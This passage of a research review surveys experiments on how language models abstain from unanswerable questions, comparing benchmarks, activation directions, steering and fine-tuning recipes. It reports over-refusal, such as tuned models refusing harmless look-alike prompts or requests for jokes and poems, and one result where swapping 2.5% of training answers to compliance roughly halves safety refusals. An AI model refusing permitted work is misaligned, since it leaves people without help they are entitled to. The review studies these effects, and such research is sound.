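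An experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the kind of fact. It mixed refusals about one to six classes of attribute into the fine-tuning data and then tested the model on each class separately, which is closer to a direct test of held-out relations than the pooled ParaRel results are. The refusals had more effect when the examples for each class covered different individuals than when the same individuals appeared in all of them, so a variety of entities seems to help. However, the paper reports no generalisation between classes, even with this variety.

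### Differences between entity types and model families

If a single signal of unfamiliarity controlled abstention, a model should treat an invented festival much like an invented election. *PhantomBench*, by Jung and Gonen, offers a way to test this. It recombines parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, including 25,510 names of events, creative works and places, and keeps only names that don't appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any reply that treats one of these invented entities as real counts as a hallucination.

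The table shows how often six models hallucinated when asked where something was or took place.

| Model | Festivals | Elections | Historical events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3% | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 4.9% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 34.1% | 10.2% | 19.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.8% | 19.7% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 57.3% | 24.8% | 37.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.4% | 67.4% | 87.1% |

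Hallucination rates differ more between models than between entity types, but the type clearly matters. Qwen 2.5 hallucinated almost five times as often about festivals as about elections, so a developer who tested it only on elections would have badly overestimated how well it abstains. Of the three types, festivals were the worst for Qwen, Mistral and Gemma 3, while historical events were the worst for Llama and Gemma 2. No single property of festivals or elections can explain that variation, so it probably depends partly on each model's training.

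Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. On the same question, averaged over a sample of all the entity types, the hallucination rate was 16.1% for Qwen 3 14B and 43.1% for Qwen 3 32B. It was 3.7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. Among Google's commercial models, the rate was 40.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 21.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 27.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

One possible reason is that the invented names are partly familiar. "Bundesvision Song Contest Twin Peaks" contains a real contest and a real television series, and a larger model may recognise more of these pieces. Jung and Gonen didn't test this explanation for the effect of size. They found that all seven open models they analysed hallucinated more when an invented name was more similar to the real names it came from, but the correlation was weak, at 0.21.

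The models that abstained most on invented concepts, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, tended to abstain more on common real ones too. As in the KGHaluBench comparison, part of the difference between model families comes from how readily they decline to answer in general.

The benchmark gives some support to using invented names as a stand-in for obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts and 0.31 with those on common ones. These correlations don't support applying results about invented subjects to unknown facts about famous ones, where Cheang and colleagues found the associated errors.

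Familiar associations can produce errors even in replies that abstain. Jung and Gonen found that 23 of 64 abstaining replies made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23, or 17.2% of the 64, at least one claim was false or referred to something that doesn't exist. When they asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B wrote that it wasn't a widely known accident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. A test that gives each reply a single label would count this reply as a successful abstention.

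## Whether models register that a question has no answer but fail to act on it

The refusal tuning that Cheang and colleagues tried left usable information inside the model unused. This suggests a third position on transfer, between the general-skill view and the cue view. A model may have a signal that covers many kinds of question, but training may connect it to "I don't know" only for the kinds it included. For example, after training on birthplace questions, a model with no information about Dalete Systems might have the signal when asked who its chief executive is and still give a name.

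*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports signs that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, can register that a question has no answer but fail to act on it. The researchers interrupted the models' reasoning on unanswerable questions and asked for an immediate answer. In a notable share of the cases where a model would otherwise have invented an answer, it correctly abstained when interrupted, and larger models did so more often. To rule out lucky abstentions, the researchers also asked the model to explain why the question was unanswerable. But that request reveals that the question has no answer, so a good explanation is weak evidence that the model had already noticed.

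*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) identifies a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones, and reports that pushing the activations along it makes models abstain. In the paper's main setting, the model has to find the answer in a supplied passage. The method generalised to other settings only "to some extent".

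### Impossible sums and impossible code

Chat models sometimes answer "0" when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and "True" when asked for the value of the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`, which raises an error because numbers have no such method. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, asked whether such models fail to represent that a question has no answer, or represent it but don't use that information when they respond.

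They built 800 pairs of maths prompts and 800 pairs of Python prompts. Both prompts in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has an answer. The maths pairs cover 16 kinds of impossibility, such as dividing by zero, and the Python pairs cover eight kinds of failure. For eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They then took three steps:

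1. On half of the data, find the 100 directions along which the activations for answerable prompts vary most. Remove these from every activation, leaving a remainder r(x). The aim is to discard differences in topic and phrasing.
2. Calculate the impossibility direction as the difference between two averages, scaled to length 1: d = (r̄_impossible − r̄_answerable) / ‖r̄_impossible − r̄_answerable‖.
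3. Score each prompt in the other half by the cosine between r(x) and d.

The AUROC of this score averaged 0.939 across the 22 combinations of model and domain, ranging from 0.841 to 0.993. Skipping the first step lowered the average only to 0.907. A single direction is therefore enough to tell most impossible prompts from answerable ones.

The signal is much weaker for some kinds of impossibility. In separate results for eight models, division by zero had an average AUROC of 0.99, while undefined trigonometric values and missing Python methods both had about 0.77. The two examples above belong to those weaker categories, so some of the wrong answers may occur because the model did not register the problem. The high scores may also be partly due to visible clues, such as a zero after a division sign or a π in a question about greatest common divisors. Du and Hu control for the length and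 difficulty of the prompts but not for these clues.

Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls safety refusals in chat models. Du and Hu calculated this refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and compared it with their impossibility direction. If models handled impossible questions the same way as harmful ones, the cosine between the two directions should have been close to 1. It averaged 0.087, an angle of 85 degrees.

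They also calculated a third direction from the impossible prompts alone, by comparing those where the model acknowledged the problem with those it answered anyway. This direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the impossibility direction and 0.08 with the refusal direction, so the signal seems to have some connection to behaviour. However, the 0.40 is imprecise because it averages six combinations of model and domain with about 50 prompts each, and the 95% interval includes zero in two of the six.

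There may be no reason for impossible sums to involve the refusal direction, since "undefined" is the right answer to the cotangent question and a model can give it without refusing. In the eight combinations for which Du and Hu give counts, the models acknowledged the problem on 48% of the impossible prompts and never used an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". The signal evidently influences many replies without going through the refusal direction, but about half the time it doesn't lead the model to acknowledge the problem.

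### Steering the models

Du and Hu tested whether the impossibility direction d influences replies by steering four models, adding or subtracting multiples of d while the models wrote. If it does, adding d should make a model call a solvable problem invalid, and subtracting d should make it answer an impossible problem that it would otherwise have flagged.

The table shows the share of replies that changed in the expected way under steering, minus the share that did so under steering with a random direction of the same size. Each figure is the largest effect among four steering strengths.

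| Model | Maths, direction added | Maths, direction subtracted | Code, direction added | Code, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 points | 38 points | 35 points | 44 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 points | 48 points | 35 points | 40 points |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 points | 21 points | 37 points | 52 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 points | 42 points | 22 points | 24 points |

Every effect is positive, so the direction can influence behaviour. However, picking the best of four strengths makes the effects look larger. Strong steering also often ruined the text. At the highest strength, at least 86% of Mistral's replies to the maths prompts were gibberish, which Du and Hu counted as unchanged. An AI-assisted process labelled the replies, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases.

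The steered models said that a value was undefined or that the code would raise an error, but they hardly ever said "I cannot" or "I don't know". Explicit refusals increased by 5 points or less in 47 of the 48 test conditions where Du and Hu could measure them. The experiment therefore supports a link between the signal and recognizing an invalid problem, which is different from admitting ignorance.

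### Before and after instruction tuning

The separation between the impossibility direction and the refusal direction seems to predate instruction tuning. Du and Hu compared six instruction-tuned models with base models on the maths prompts. The impossibility direction already worked in the base models, with an average AUROC of 0.977. Its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.037 higher on average in the tuned models, and the largest increase was 0.110. The cosine was virtually the same in the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the only pair certain to share the same pretraining.

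This fits the third position. Pretraining supplies the signal, and later training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without bringing the two directions much closer together. The comparison leaves out the direction based on the models' own acknowledgements, because base models don't follow instructions well enough to produce the replies needed to compute it. Instruction tuning might have strengthened the link between the signal and that direction without changing the signal's angle to safety refusal.

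### Facts and false premises

The results are weaker for questions about facts. Du and Hu used 800 pairs of questions, each about a passage that answers only one of the two. Adding the direction raised the share of replies saying that the answer was missing by 4 to 24 percentage points more than adding a random direction did. They couldn't properly test subtracting the direction, because each model abstained on at most four of the unanswerable questions without steering. In a broader test on 16 models with a cruder measure, steering cut invented answers by an average of 13 points on maths, 9 on code and 0.4 on facts.

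The signal that a question has no answer carries over somewhat better. Du and Hu fitted a direction on the maths prompts and used it to detect two other kinds of unanswerable question in eight models. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 on maths word problems with missing information and from 0.59 to 0.90 on questions with false premises, so in the worst cases the direction was barely useful. Prompt length alone separated the answerable word problems from the unanswerable ones almost perfectly, but the general method still reached an AUROC of 0.799 on a subset with matched lengths.

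When a direction from maths was used on code, or the reverse, the AUROC fell by an average of 0.080, from about 0.94 to about 0.86. Du and Hu treat this as evidence against a single signal for all unanswerable questions. But the drop also shows that the directions kept most of their ability to separate the prompts in the other domain.

None of these tests covers a well-formed question about a real fact that the model has not learned. The signals for familiar names are more relevant to such questions, but they help little when the name is familiar and only the fact is missing.

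### Refusals of unknown and unsafe requests

A second study found far more overlap with safety refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts. In their example, a user asks in separate prompts how to find the phone numbers of a fictional character named Zane Carter, a woman in the user's apartment building, the Library of Congress and the building's management office. The model should decline the first request because it can't know the number and the second to protect the woman's privacy. The other two are controls.

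They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they had trained on both kinds of refusal. At every layer, they subtracted the activation for each control from the activation for the matching refused prompt and averaged the differences. This gave one direction for knowledge refusals and another for safety refusals. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine was between 0.699 and 0.794 in the six models (an angle of 37 to 46 degrees). For two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, the cosines were 0.781 and 0.721.

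Son and colleagues add that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 onto the line halfway between them. This sounds like further evidence, but it follows from the cosine c by the formula

projection = √((1 + c)/2).

Two directions at right angles would still score 0.71.

The two kinds of refusal differ mainly in the last layers. There, the shared direction makes words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely. Where the two directions differ, the knowledge direction is associated with words such as "presently", and the safety direction with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then settles on the reason. When they added either direction to the activations for harmless control prompts, Llama refused many more of them, Qwen somewhat more and Gemma only a few more.

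Son and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell refused prompts from controls. A classifier trained on safety prompts was right on 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but one trained on knowledge prompts was right on only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. They think safety refusals depend more on the shared part of the mechanism and knowledge refusals on something more specific.

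Two simpler explanations could account for the lopsided result. The knowledge classifier may have learned to detect invented names, which the safety prompts lack. It classified about 95% of knowledge prompts correctly, whereas the safety classifier was correct on only 82 to 86% of safety prompts. Accuracy also depends on the classifier's threshold. The knowledge classifier might rank the safety prompts correctly and still put most of them on the same side of its threshold. An AUROC for each direction of transfer would show whether this happened.

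### Training on one kind of refusal

If the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism, training on one should affect the other. Son and colleagues collected evidence on this while choosing their training recipe. They trained some versions of each model only on safety examples and others only on knowledge examples, then asked them TriviaQA questions.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
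| Llama 3 8B | Before | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| | Safety examples | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% |
| | Knowledge examples | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Before | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| | Safety examples | 39.5% | 20.6% | 40.0% |
| | Knowledge examples | 43.8% | 11.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Before | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% |
| | Safety examples | 45.5% | 12.6% | 41.9% |
| | Knowledge examples | 53.3% | 9.2% | 37.5% |

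Safety training made all three models decline more trivia questions, but in two of them this had little to do with whether they could answer correctly. Llama's right answers fell by 23% and its wrong ones by only 3%, while Gemma lost about a third of each. Only Qwen lost a clearly larger share of its wrong answers (32%) than of its right ones (13%). Knowledge training was much more selective and removed more than half of the wrong answers in every model. Safety training also damaged general ability (Gemma's MMLU score fell from 71% to 57%), so some of the missing right answers may reflect poorer recall.

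Knowledge training affected safety behaviour too. Son and colleagues tested the models on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Llama's refusal rate on these rose from 26% to 60% and Qwen's from 35% to 55%, while Gemma's fell from 83% to 69%. The increases are surprisingly large given how weakly the knowledge classifier transferred.

### Why the two studies disagree

Several differences between the two studies could explain why the cosine was 0.09 in one and 0.7 or more in the other.

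One difference is that Du and Hu removed the 100 main directions of variation before comparing, and Son and colleagues did not. When Du and Hu left those directions in, their average cosine rose to 0.240, and for Gemma 3 4B on code it reached 0.781. About 81% of this larger overlap came from the directions they normally remove, which they attribute to topic and format. Some of that overlap may still matter, because the refusal direction alone separated impossible maths problems from solvable ones with an average AUROC of 0.834. But a cosine of 0.240 is still far below 0.7, so the choice of subspace explains only part of the gap. Son and colleagues also report the cosine from the layer where it is highest, which raises their figure.

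The selection of prompts probably matters more. Son and colleagues began this stage with 269 sets and kept the 213 where all six models refused both requests and answered both controls. A model's activation at the end of a prompt partly reflects the reply it is about to write. If both kinds of request lead to "I'm sorry", their activations will share whatever prepares the model to write those words. Du and Hu's impossible sums never led to an explicit refusal, so the direction they found does not include that preparation.

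On this reading, both results can be right. A model that declines because it doesn't know the answer uses many of the same internal mechanisms as in safety refusals, but if it registers that a sum is impossible and answers anyway, that signal has not reached those mechanisms. The third position predicts this, though Son and colleagues' data can't confirm it because they excluded every set in which a model failed to refuse.

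The overlap may also be inflated because many of the knowledge prompts deal with sensitive matters, including personal data, malware and weapons. The request for Zane Carter's number, for example, looks like a request for a private phone number, while its control concerns a public library. A model might refuse the first partly on privacy grounds, in which case the supposed knowledge direction would already include some safety refusal. A human review of 75 sets confirmed that the two requests differed in meaning, but it did not establish why the models refused them. Son and colleagues repeated the analysis on 125 new sets and got a cosine of 0.756, but those sets also came from a safety benchmark.

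Researchers could test most of these explanations with existing materials. They could restore the 56 discarded sets and, for each model, compare the unknown requests it declined with the ones it answered. If the overlap with safety refusal appeared only in the declined requests, the overlap would reflect the decision to refuse, not the recognition that something is unknown. They could also repeat the analysis with neutral questions about invented subjects, such as which constellation a fictional star is in. Applying Du and Hu's projection to the prompts of Son and colleagues would show how much the subspace matters.

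### A score that transfers with a threshold that doesn't

A model can also fail to act on its internal signal correctly because the threshold for abstaining is in the wrong place. If a new kind of question shifts every internal score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the model can abstain much more or less often.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for known questions and 2 for unknown ones, and the model abstains when the score is above 1.

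| Shift in all scores | Abstains on unknown | Abstains on known | Refusal gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% | 68 points | 0.92 |
| Down by 1.5 | 31% | 1% | 30 points | 0.92 |
| Up by 1.5 | 99% | 69% | 30 points | 0.92 |

A new threshold would restore all of the skill, although a tester who looked only at the refusal gap would conclude that more than half of it had failed to transfer.

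*You Only Pass Once* reports a case in which a model registered that questions had no answer but failed to act on it. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 7B to answer questions from the MuSiQue dataset or reply "cannot answer". They then tested it on HellaSwag, counting a response as correct if the model gave the right answer or abstained where the information was missing. It scored 68.2%. When they instead had it abstain on the quarter of questions with the highest probability of "cannot answer", the result rose to 74.4%. On another new dataset, the same change raised it from 73.3% to 81.0%. These probabilities ranked the questions well throughout, with AUROCs of 0.918 or more.

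A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed in opposite ways depending on which dataset it was trained on. After training on one dataset, it abstained on only 8% of the HellaSwag questions that lacked the necessary information. After training on MuSiQue, it abstained on 70% of the HellaSwag questions it should have answered. Training the larger model on two datasets reduced its needless abstentions, and it scored 74.4% on HellaSwag with or without a new threshold.

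There are two reasons to be cautious about the gains from a new threshold. First, the researchers knew that a quarter of the test questions lacked the information needed to answer them, and a developer usually won't know that proportion. Second, the original model, without the training, reached 78.4% when they gave it a "cannot answer" option and set its threshold in the same way. The training therefore didn't create the transferable score, and it made the system slightly worse on the new dataset.

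A second experiment in *You Only Pass Once* compared training against simply reading the signal. The task was to judge whether a passage contained enough information to answer a question. The researchers fitted each method on one of four datasets and tested it on all four.

| Method, with Qwen2.5 7B | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction (difference between two averages) | 82.5% | 80.2% |
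| Trained add-on | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Light fine-tuning of the weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the untrained model | 71.3% | 71.3% |

The fine-tuned model did best on its own dataset but worse than the untrained model on the others, while the fixed direction performed almost as well on new datasets. This strongly supports the idea that a general signal exists and that training can fail to make general use of it. But the comparison favours the fixed direction, which got a new threshold for each test dataset, while the trained methods kept their old ones. Half of the questions in each dataset were unanswerable, so the median score was an ideal threshold. Some of the trained methods' drop in performance may come from their thresholds.

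The signal also seems to generalize better in larger models. A direction fitted on one dataset and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.74 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.88 in the 7-billion-parameter model, across every pairing of five datasets.

All of these questions came with their own context, so the model needed only to notice that something was missing from the text. For facts that a model has to remember, the ParaRel results of Zhang and colleagues allow a rough check. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the known and unknown questions, in standard deviations, is

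D = z(abstention rate on unknown) − z(abstention rate on known),

where z is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For LLaMA-13B, D was 1.95 on the trained relations and 1.33 on the held-out ones. With D = 1.33, the best possible threshold would give a refusal gap of about 49 points, and the model's actual gap was 46. A better threshold would thus have recovered only about 3 of the 21 points lost in the move to new relations.

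This suggests that the score itself got worse, but pooling the relations could produce the same result. If the scores shift up for some held-out relations and down for others, the pooled scores for known and unknown questions overlap more, even when the model separates the two equally well within each relation. Fixing that would require a separate threshold for each relation rather than a single new one.

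## Supervised fine-tuning: which examples make abstention spread

A developer can't easily set a separate threshold for every kind of question, but may be able to choose training examples that make abstention carry over better. Recent experiments have varied both the questions paired with "I don't know" and the ordinary answers mixed in with them.

### Fitting the answers to what the model knows

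Ordinary instruction tuning can itself teach a model to guess, because the human-written answers contain facts that the model never learned. *Stick to What You Know* compares several ways of removing such facts from a set of 3,468 prompts and answers. Each method rewrites the answers differently, then fine-tunes the same base model, Qwen3 4B, on the result:

- FLAME replaces the human answer with the base model's own answer whenever the prompt calls for factual knowledge. The model may have made up some of that answer.
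- UNIT_cut keeps the human answer but deletes claims that the model considers improbable.
- Evidence Rewrite starts from the base model's own answer, checks each claim against Wikipedia, and has a second model write up the supported claims.
- Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and quizzes the base model on each factual claim, using five questions with two sampled answers each. A claim stays if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. A second model then removes the other claims.

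Evidence Rewrite and Recall Rewrite replace a response with a refusal if too little information is left. Recall Rewrite did this for 302 prompts, including one that gave some of a song's lyrics and asked for its name. The human answer was "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but the base model said "Beautiful Day" by U2 all ten times. Labeling answers by the model's consistency would have marked this confident error as knowledge.

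The test was UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In the table, the first figure in each cell is precision, the share of refusals that were on unanswerable questions. The second is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused.

| Training answers | False premises | Invented concepts | Swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 83.1% / 56.6% | 79.0% / 43.9% | 67.7% / 50.7% |
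| FLAME | 82.4% / 55.5% | 77.7% / 43.9% | 67.8% / 53.1% |
| UNIT_cut | 77.8% / 59.1% | 72.5% / 37.7% | 65.9% / 61.7% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 83.5% / 54.8% | 76.4% / 39.1% | 67.2% / 49.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 74.0% / 64.1% | 71.4% / 66.3% | 62.6% / 79.1% |

Recall Rewrite had the highest recall and the lowest precision on all three tests. Converting the scores into refusal rates helps show how much of the higher recall came from better judgement. The last column gives D, the distance between the two groups of questions in standard deviations, calculated with the same formula as for ParaRel.

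| Test | Training answers | Refuses unanswerable | Refuses answerable | Refusal gap | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Human-written | 56.6% | 11.4% | 45.2 points | 1.37 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 22.5% | 41.6 points | 1.12 |
| Invented concepts | Human-written | 43.9% | 11.7% | 32.2 points | 1.04 |
| | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 26.5% | 39.8 points | 1.05 |
| Swapped nouns | Human-written | 50.7% | 24.1% | 26.6 points | 0.72 |
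| | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 47.3% | 31.8 points | 0.88 |

On invented concepts, recall rose by 22 points but D hardly changed. The model mostly just refused more readily, which widened the gap because its old threshold for refusing had been too strict. Its ability to tell the two kinds of question apart got worse on false premises and improved somewhat only on the test with swapped nouns. If a paper reported only recall, all three results could look like strong transfer to new reasons for having no answer.

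The study's preferred summary, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), also makes the results look better than they are. Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 of the methods in the table on every test, between 68.7% and 69.9%, but a model that refused every question would score 66.7%, with a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

These figures may make Recall Rewrite look worse than it is, because a small model doesn't know the answer to every answerable question. Its refusals were more selective when it was asked for biographies of real people. It declined 252 of 500. The model trained on human-written answers attempted 248 of those 252, and in 224 of those attempts, fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, that model described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer.

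### The answers that accompany the refusals

The most informative experiment in *Stick to What You Know* kept the prompts and the number of refusals fixed and changed only the other answers. Every training set had 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers. Depending on the set, all, half or none of the factual claims in the ordinary answers were known to the model.

| Known claims in the ordinary answers | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Other entities refused, out of 500 |
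|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 97 |
| 50% | 13 | 45 |
| 0% | 4 | 22 |

The same number of refusals therefore had a large effect or almost none, depending on the answers they were mixed with. This fits Kang and colleagues' account, which implies that answers full of unfamiliar facts weaken the effect of the refusals. For this reason, developers who add a few hundred refusals to a large instruction-tuning set may get little abstention.

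The experiment used one base model and one dataset. The answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the fully known set and 12.6 in the fully unknown set. Reducing the number of refusals in the training data from 302 to 100 also reduced the number of biographies that the standard version of Recall Rewrite refused, from 252 to 66.

Some refusals spread to the wrong tasks. The rewriting model had refused a few prompts that need no factual knowledge, such as "Tell me a funny joke!" The fine-tuned model then refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for jokes, poems, riddles and raps.

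The model refused none of 1,319 school maths problems, although 95 of the 302 training refusals involved code and might have made it refuse other technical tasks. Its coding score didn't fall either, but that test allows ten attempts per problem, so it could miss occasional refusals. A few bad labels seem to have made the model refuse similar requests, but not all requests.

### Tracing abstention to individual examples

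Another way to find out which examples matter is to estimate the effect of each one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for 64,000 examples of ordinary instruction tuning. They used an influence function,

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L(z, θ) is the loss on training example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the overall training loss. The function f is the average log-probability the model gives to abstaining replies on 300 separate questions. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight would make abstention more likely.

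One high-scoring training example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal because she is fictional. A low-scoring one paired a question about whether two pieces of music were similar with a vague comparison. Luo and colleagues retrained the models after changing either the 1,600 highest-scoring or the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or replaced the answers but kept the prompts.

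Deleting or reweighting the examples had small and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Replacing their answers with abstentions worked much better. Doing this for the lowest-scoring examples raised OLMo 2 7B's recall on unanswerable questions from 46.9% to 63.3%, compared with only 50.2% for randomly chosen examples.

But precision fell from 77.0% to 67.7%, and accuracy stayed at about 70%. Accuracy is the share of all questions on which the model correctly chose whether to abstain, so training added about as many mistaken abstentions as correct ones. The other three models showed the same pattern. In all four, the more effective of the two sets raised recall by 14 to 21 points but changed accuracy by less than one point.

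Luo and colleagues give exact results for deletion and reweighting only for a second experiment, on safety refusal. The table gives OLMo 2 7B's scores on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The model scored 84.1% before any changes.

| Change to the selected examples | Highest-scoring | Lowest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 81.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
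| Delete them | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| Replace the answers with refusals | 85.9% | 83.8% | 84.4% |
| Replace the answers with compliance | 41.6% | 58.4% | 63.1% |

Doubling the weight of the highest-scoring examples slightly reduced refusals, though it should have increased them. Replacing 2.5% of the training answers with compliant ones roughly halved the HarmBench score. Replacing the same answers with refusals barely changed that score, which was already high, but lowered the model's score on a test of harmless requests that look dangerous from 51.6% to 25.2%.

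Abstention increased most on questions that had no known answer or rested on a false premise, the two kinds that made up most of the 300 questions used to score the examples. On questions with missing context, replacing the answers to the selected examples often worked less well than replacing the answers to randomly chosen ones. Luo and colleagues see this as a strength because the change stays within the targeted kinds of question. For a developer who wants abstention to spread, it suggests that choosing examples to match one kind of unanswerable question strengthens abstention mainly on that kind.

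Examples chosen using one model also seem to work for others. Luo and colleagues used scores from OLMo 2 1B to choose examples for the other three models, including Qwen and Gemma models, and these examples generally worked better than randomly chosen ones.

### Refusing a topic and everything under it

*Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024) introduces SELECT, a benchmark that tests how far a refusal spreads when the boundary is known in advance. It uses 394 harmless concepts from a knowledge graph, which arranges them from general to specific. After being taught to refuse questions about one concept, such as rivers, a model should also refuse questions about its descendants, such as the Nile. It should still answer questions about the concept's siblings, such as oceans, and its ancestors, such as bodies of water.

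This is instructed refusal, since the models can answer many questions about rivers. The setup tests whether fine-tuning ties refusal to a meaning or only to the words in the examples, but it can't show whether a model can detect gaps in its knowledge.

The table averages results for four open models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The last column is the refusal rate on descendants minus the rate on siblings and ancestors.

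| Method | Refuses the concept | Refuses descendants | Refuses siblings and ancestors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with an instruction | 77.5% | 54.1% | 20.7% | 33.4 points |
| Prompt with examples and reasoning | 92.2% | 71.9% | 33.0% | 38.9 points |
| Steering the activations | 87.2% | 60.7% | 13.6% | 47.1 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7% | 79.4% | 30.8% | 48.6 points |
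| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63.1% | 46.1% | 14.9% | 31.2 points |

Fine-tuning lost only 7 points between the concept and its descendants, compared with 20 to 26 for the two kinds of prompt and for steering. But the comparison favours fine-tuning, because half of the questions the models were trained to refuse were about descendants, which gave them a chance to learn that the refusal covered narrower concepts. The prompt with an instruction had no such examples, and the prompt with reasoning had two.

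Results also varied widely between models. With only an instruction, Gemma 2 2B refused 6.0% of questions about descendants and Mistral 7B refused 87.6%. Vasisht and colleagues estimate that at most 35% of failures occurred because a model didn't know that one concept falls under another.

Fine-tuned models were worse at distinguishing questions they should refuse from those they should answer when the concepts were combined, as in "books about people". They answered only 47.7% of questions about sibling and ancestor concepts, which they should have answered. So fine-tuning can extend a refusal to new, related topics, but it often makes models refuse related questions they should answer.

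No later study seems to have used this design for questions a model can't answer. One could train a model to abstain on the unknown members of a category, such as little-known rivers, and then measure the refusal gap separately for lakes, cities and people. This would show how far abstention due to ignorance spreads as subjects become less like the training examples.

### Conflicting labels

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes over-refusal to two conflicts in the training labels. Questions that the model represents similarly can get opposite labels, and training changes what the model knows while the labels stay the same.

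A simple calculation shows why similar questions cause trouble. Suppose the model can't tell the questions in some group apart, and a share p of them have "I don't know" as the target. It has to give all of them the same probability q of abstaining, and training minimises

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p. The model then abstains on known and unknown questions equally often.

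In Gekhman and colleagues' data, p would be 53% for birthplaces and 5% for countries. Suppose a model recognised the relation but learned nothing about individual subjects. If it always gave its most probable reply, it would refuse every birthplace question and answer every country question. Across both relations, it would refuse 92% of unknown questions and 33% of known ones. The refusal gap would look excellent at 59 points, although it would be zero within each relation.

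Labelling errors can create the same conflict. Recall Rewrite removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596, but kept a claim that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw that year. The base model had given the right year in nine of ten answers about the removed claim, but it failed the quiz because it also named the wrong city in response to three of the questions.

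The other conflict arises because fine-tuning disturbs the model's memory. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B with the version of R-Tuning that teaches a model to reply "I don't know". The reported rates imply that 152 test questions were labelled known and 148 unknown.

Before tuning, the model answered 119 of the known questions correctly. Afterwards it answered 85 correctly, got 51 wrong and refused 16. It also answered 11 of the unknown questions correctly, up from one. Sampling noise may explain some of these changes, but labels based on the original model poorly predicted what the tuned model could answer.

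*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* deals with such shifts using a method called CRaFT, which first records whether the model answers each question correctly and how certain it is. It then gives the model a rehearsal round of training and measures both again. CRaFT uses the changes, which show how the model's knowledge is shifting, to select examples for the real training run. *GRAIT* (2025) instead builds the training data using gradients, which show how an example would change the model's weights. Both methods aim mainly to reduce over-refusal, but reducing it on familiar questions doesn't guarantee better transfer to new relations.

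Fixed labels can also distort the evaluation. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) sorts its test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. If fine-tuning enables the model to answer a question it originally got wrong, the ideal response under this scheme is still to abstain.

The order of training can also matter. Son and colleagues found that teaching their models safety refusals before knowledge refusals substantially reduced both general ability and correct answers to factual questions, while teaching knowledge refusals first preserved both.

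### Adding documents to the question

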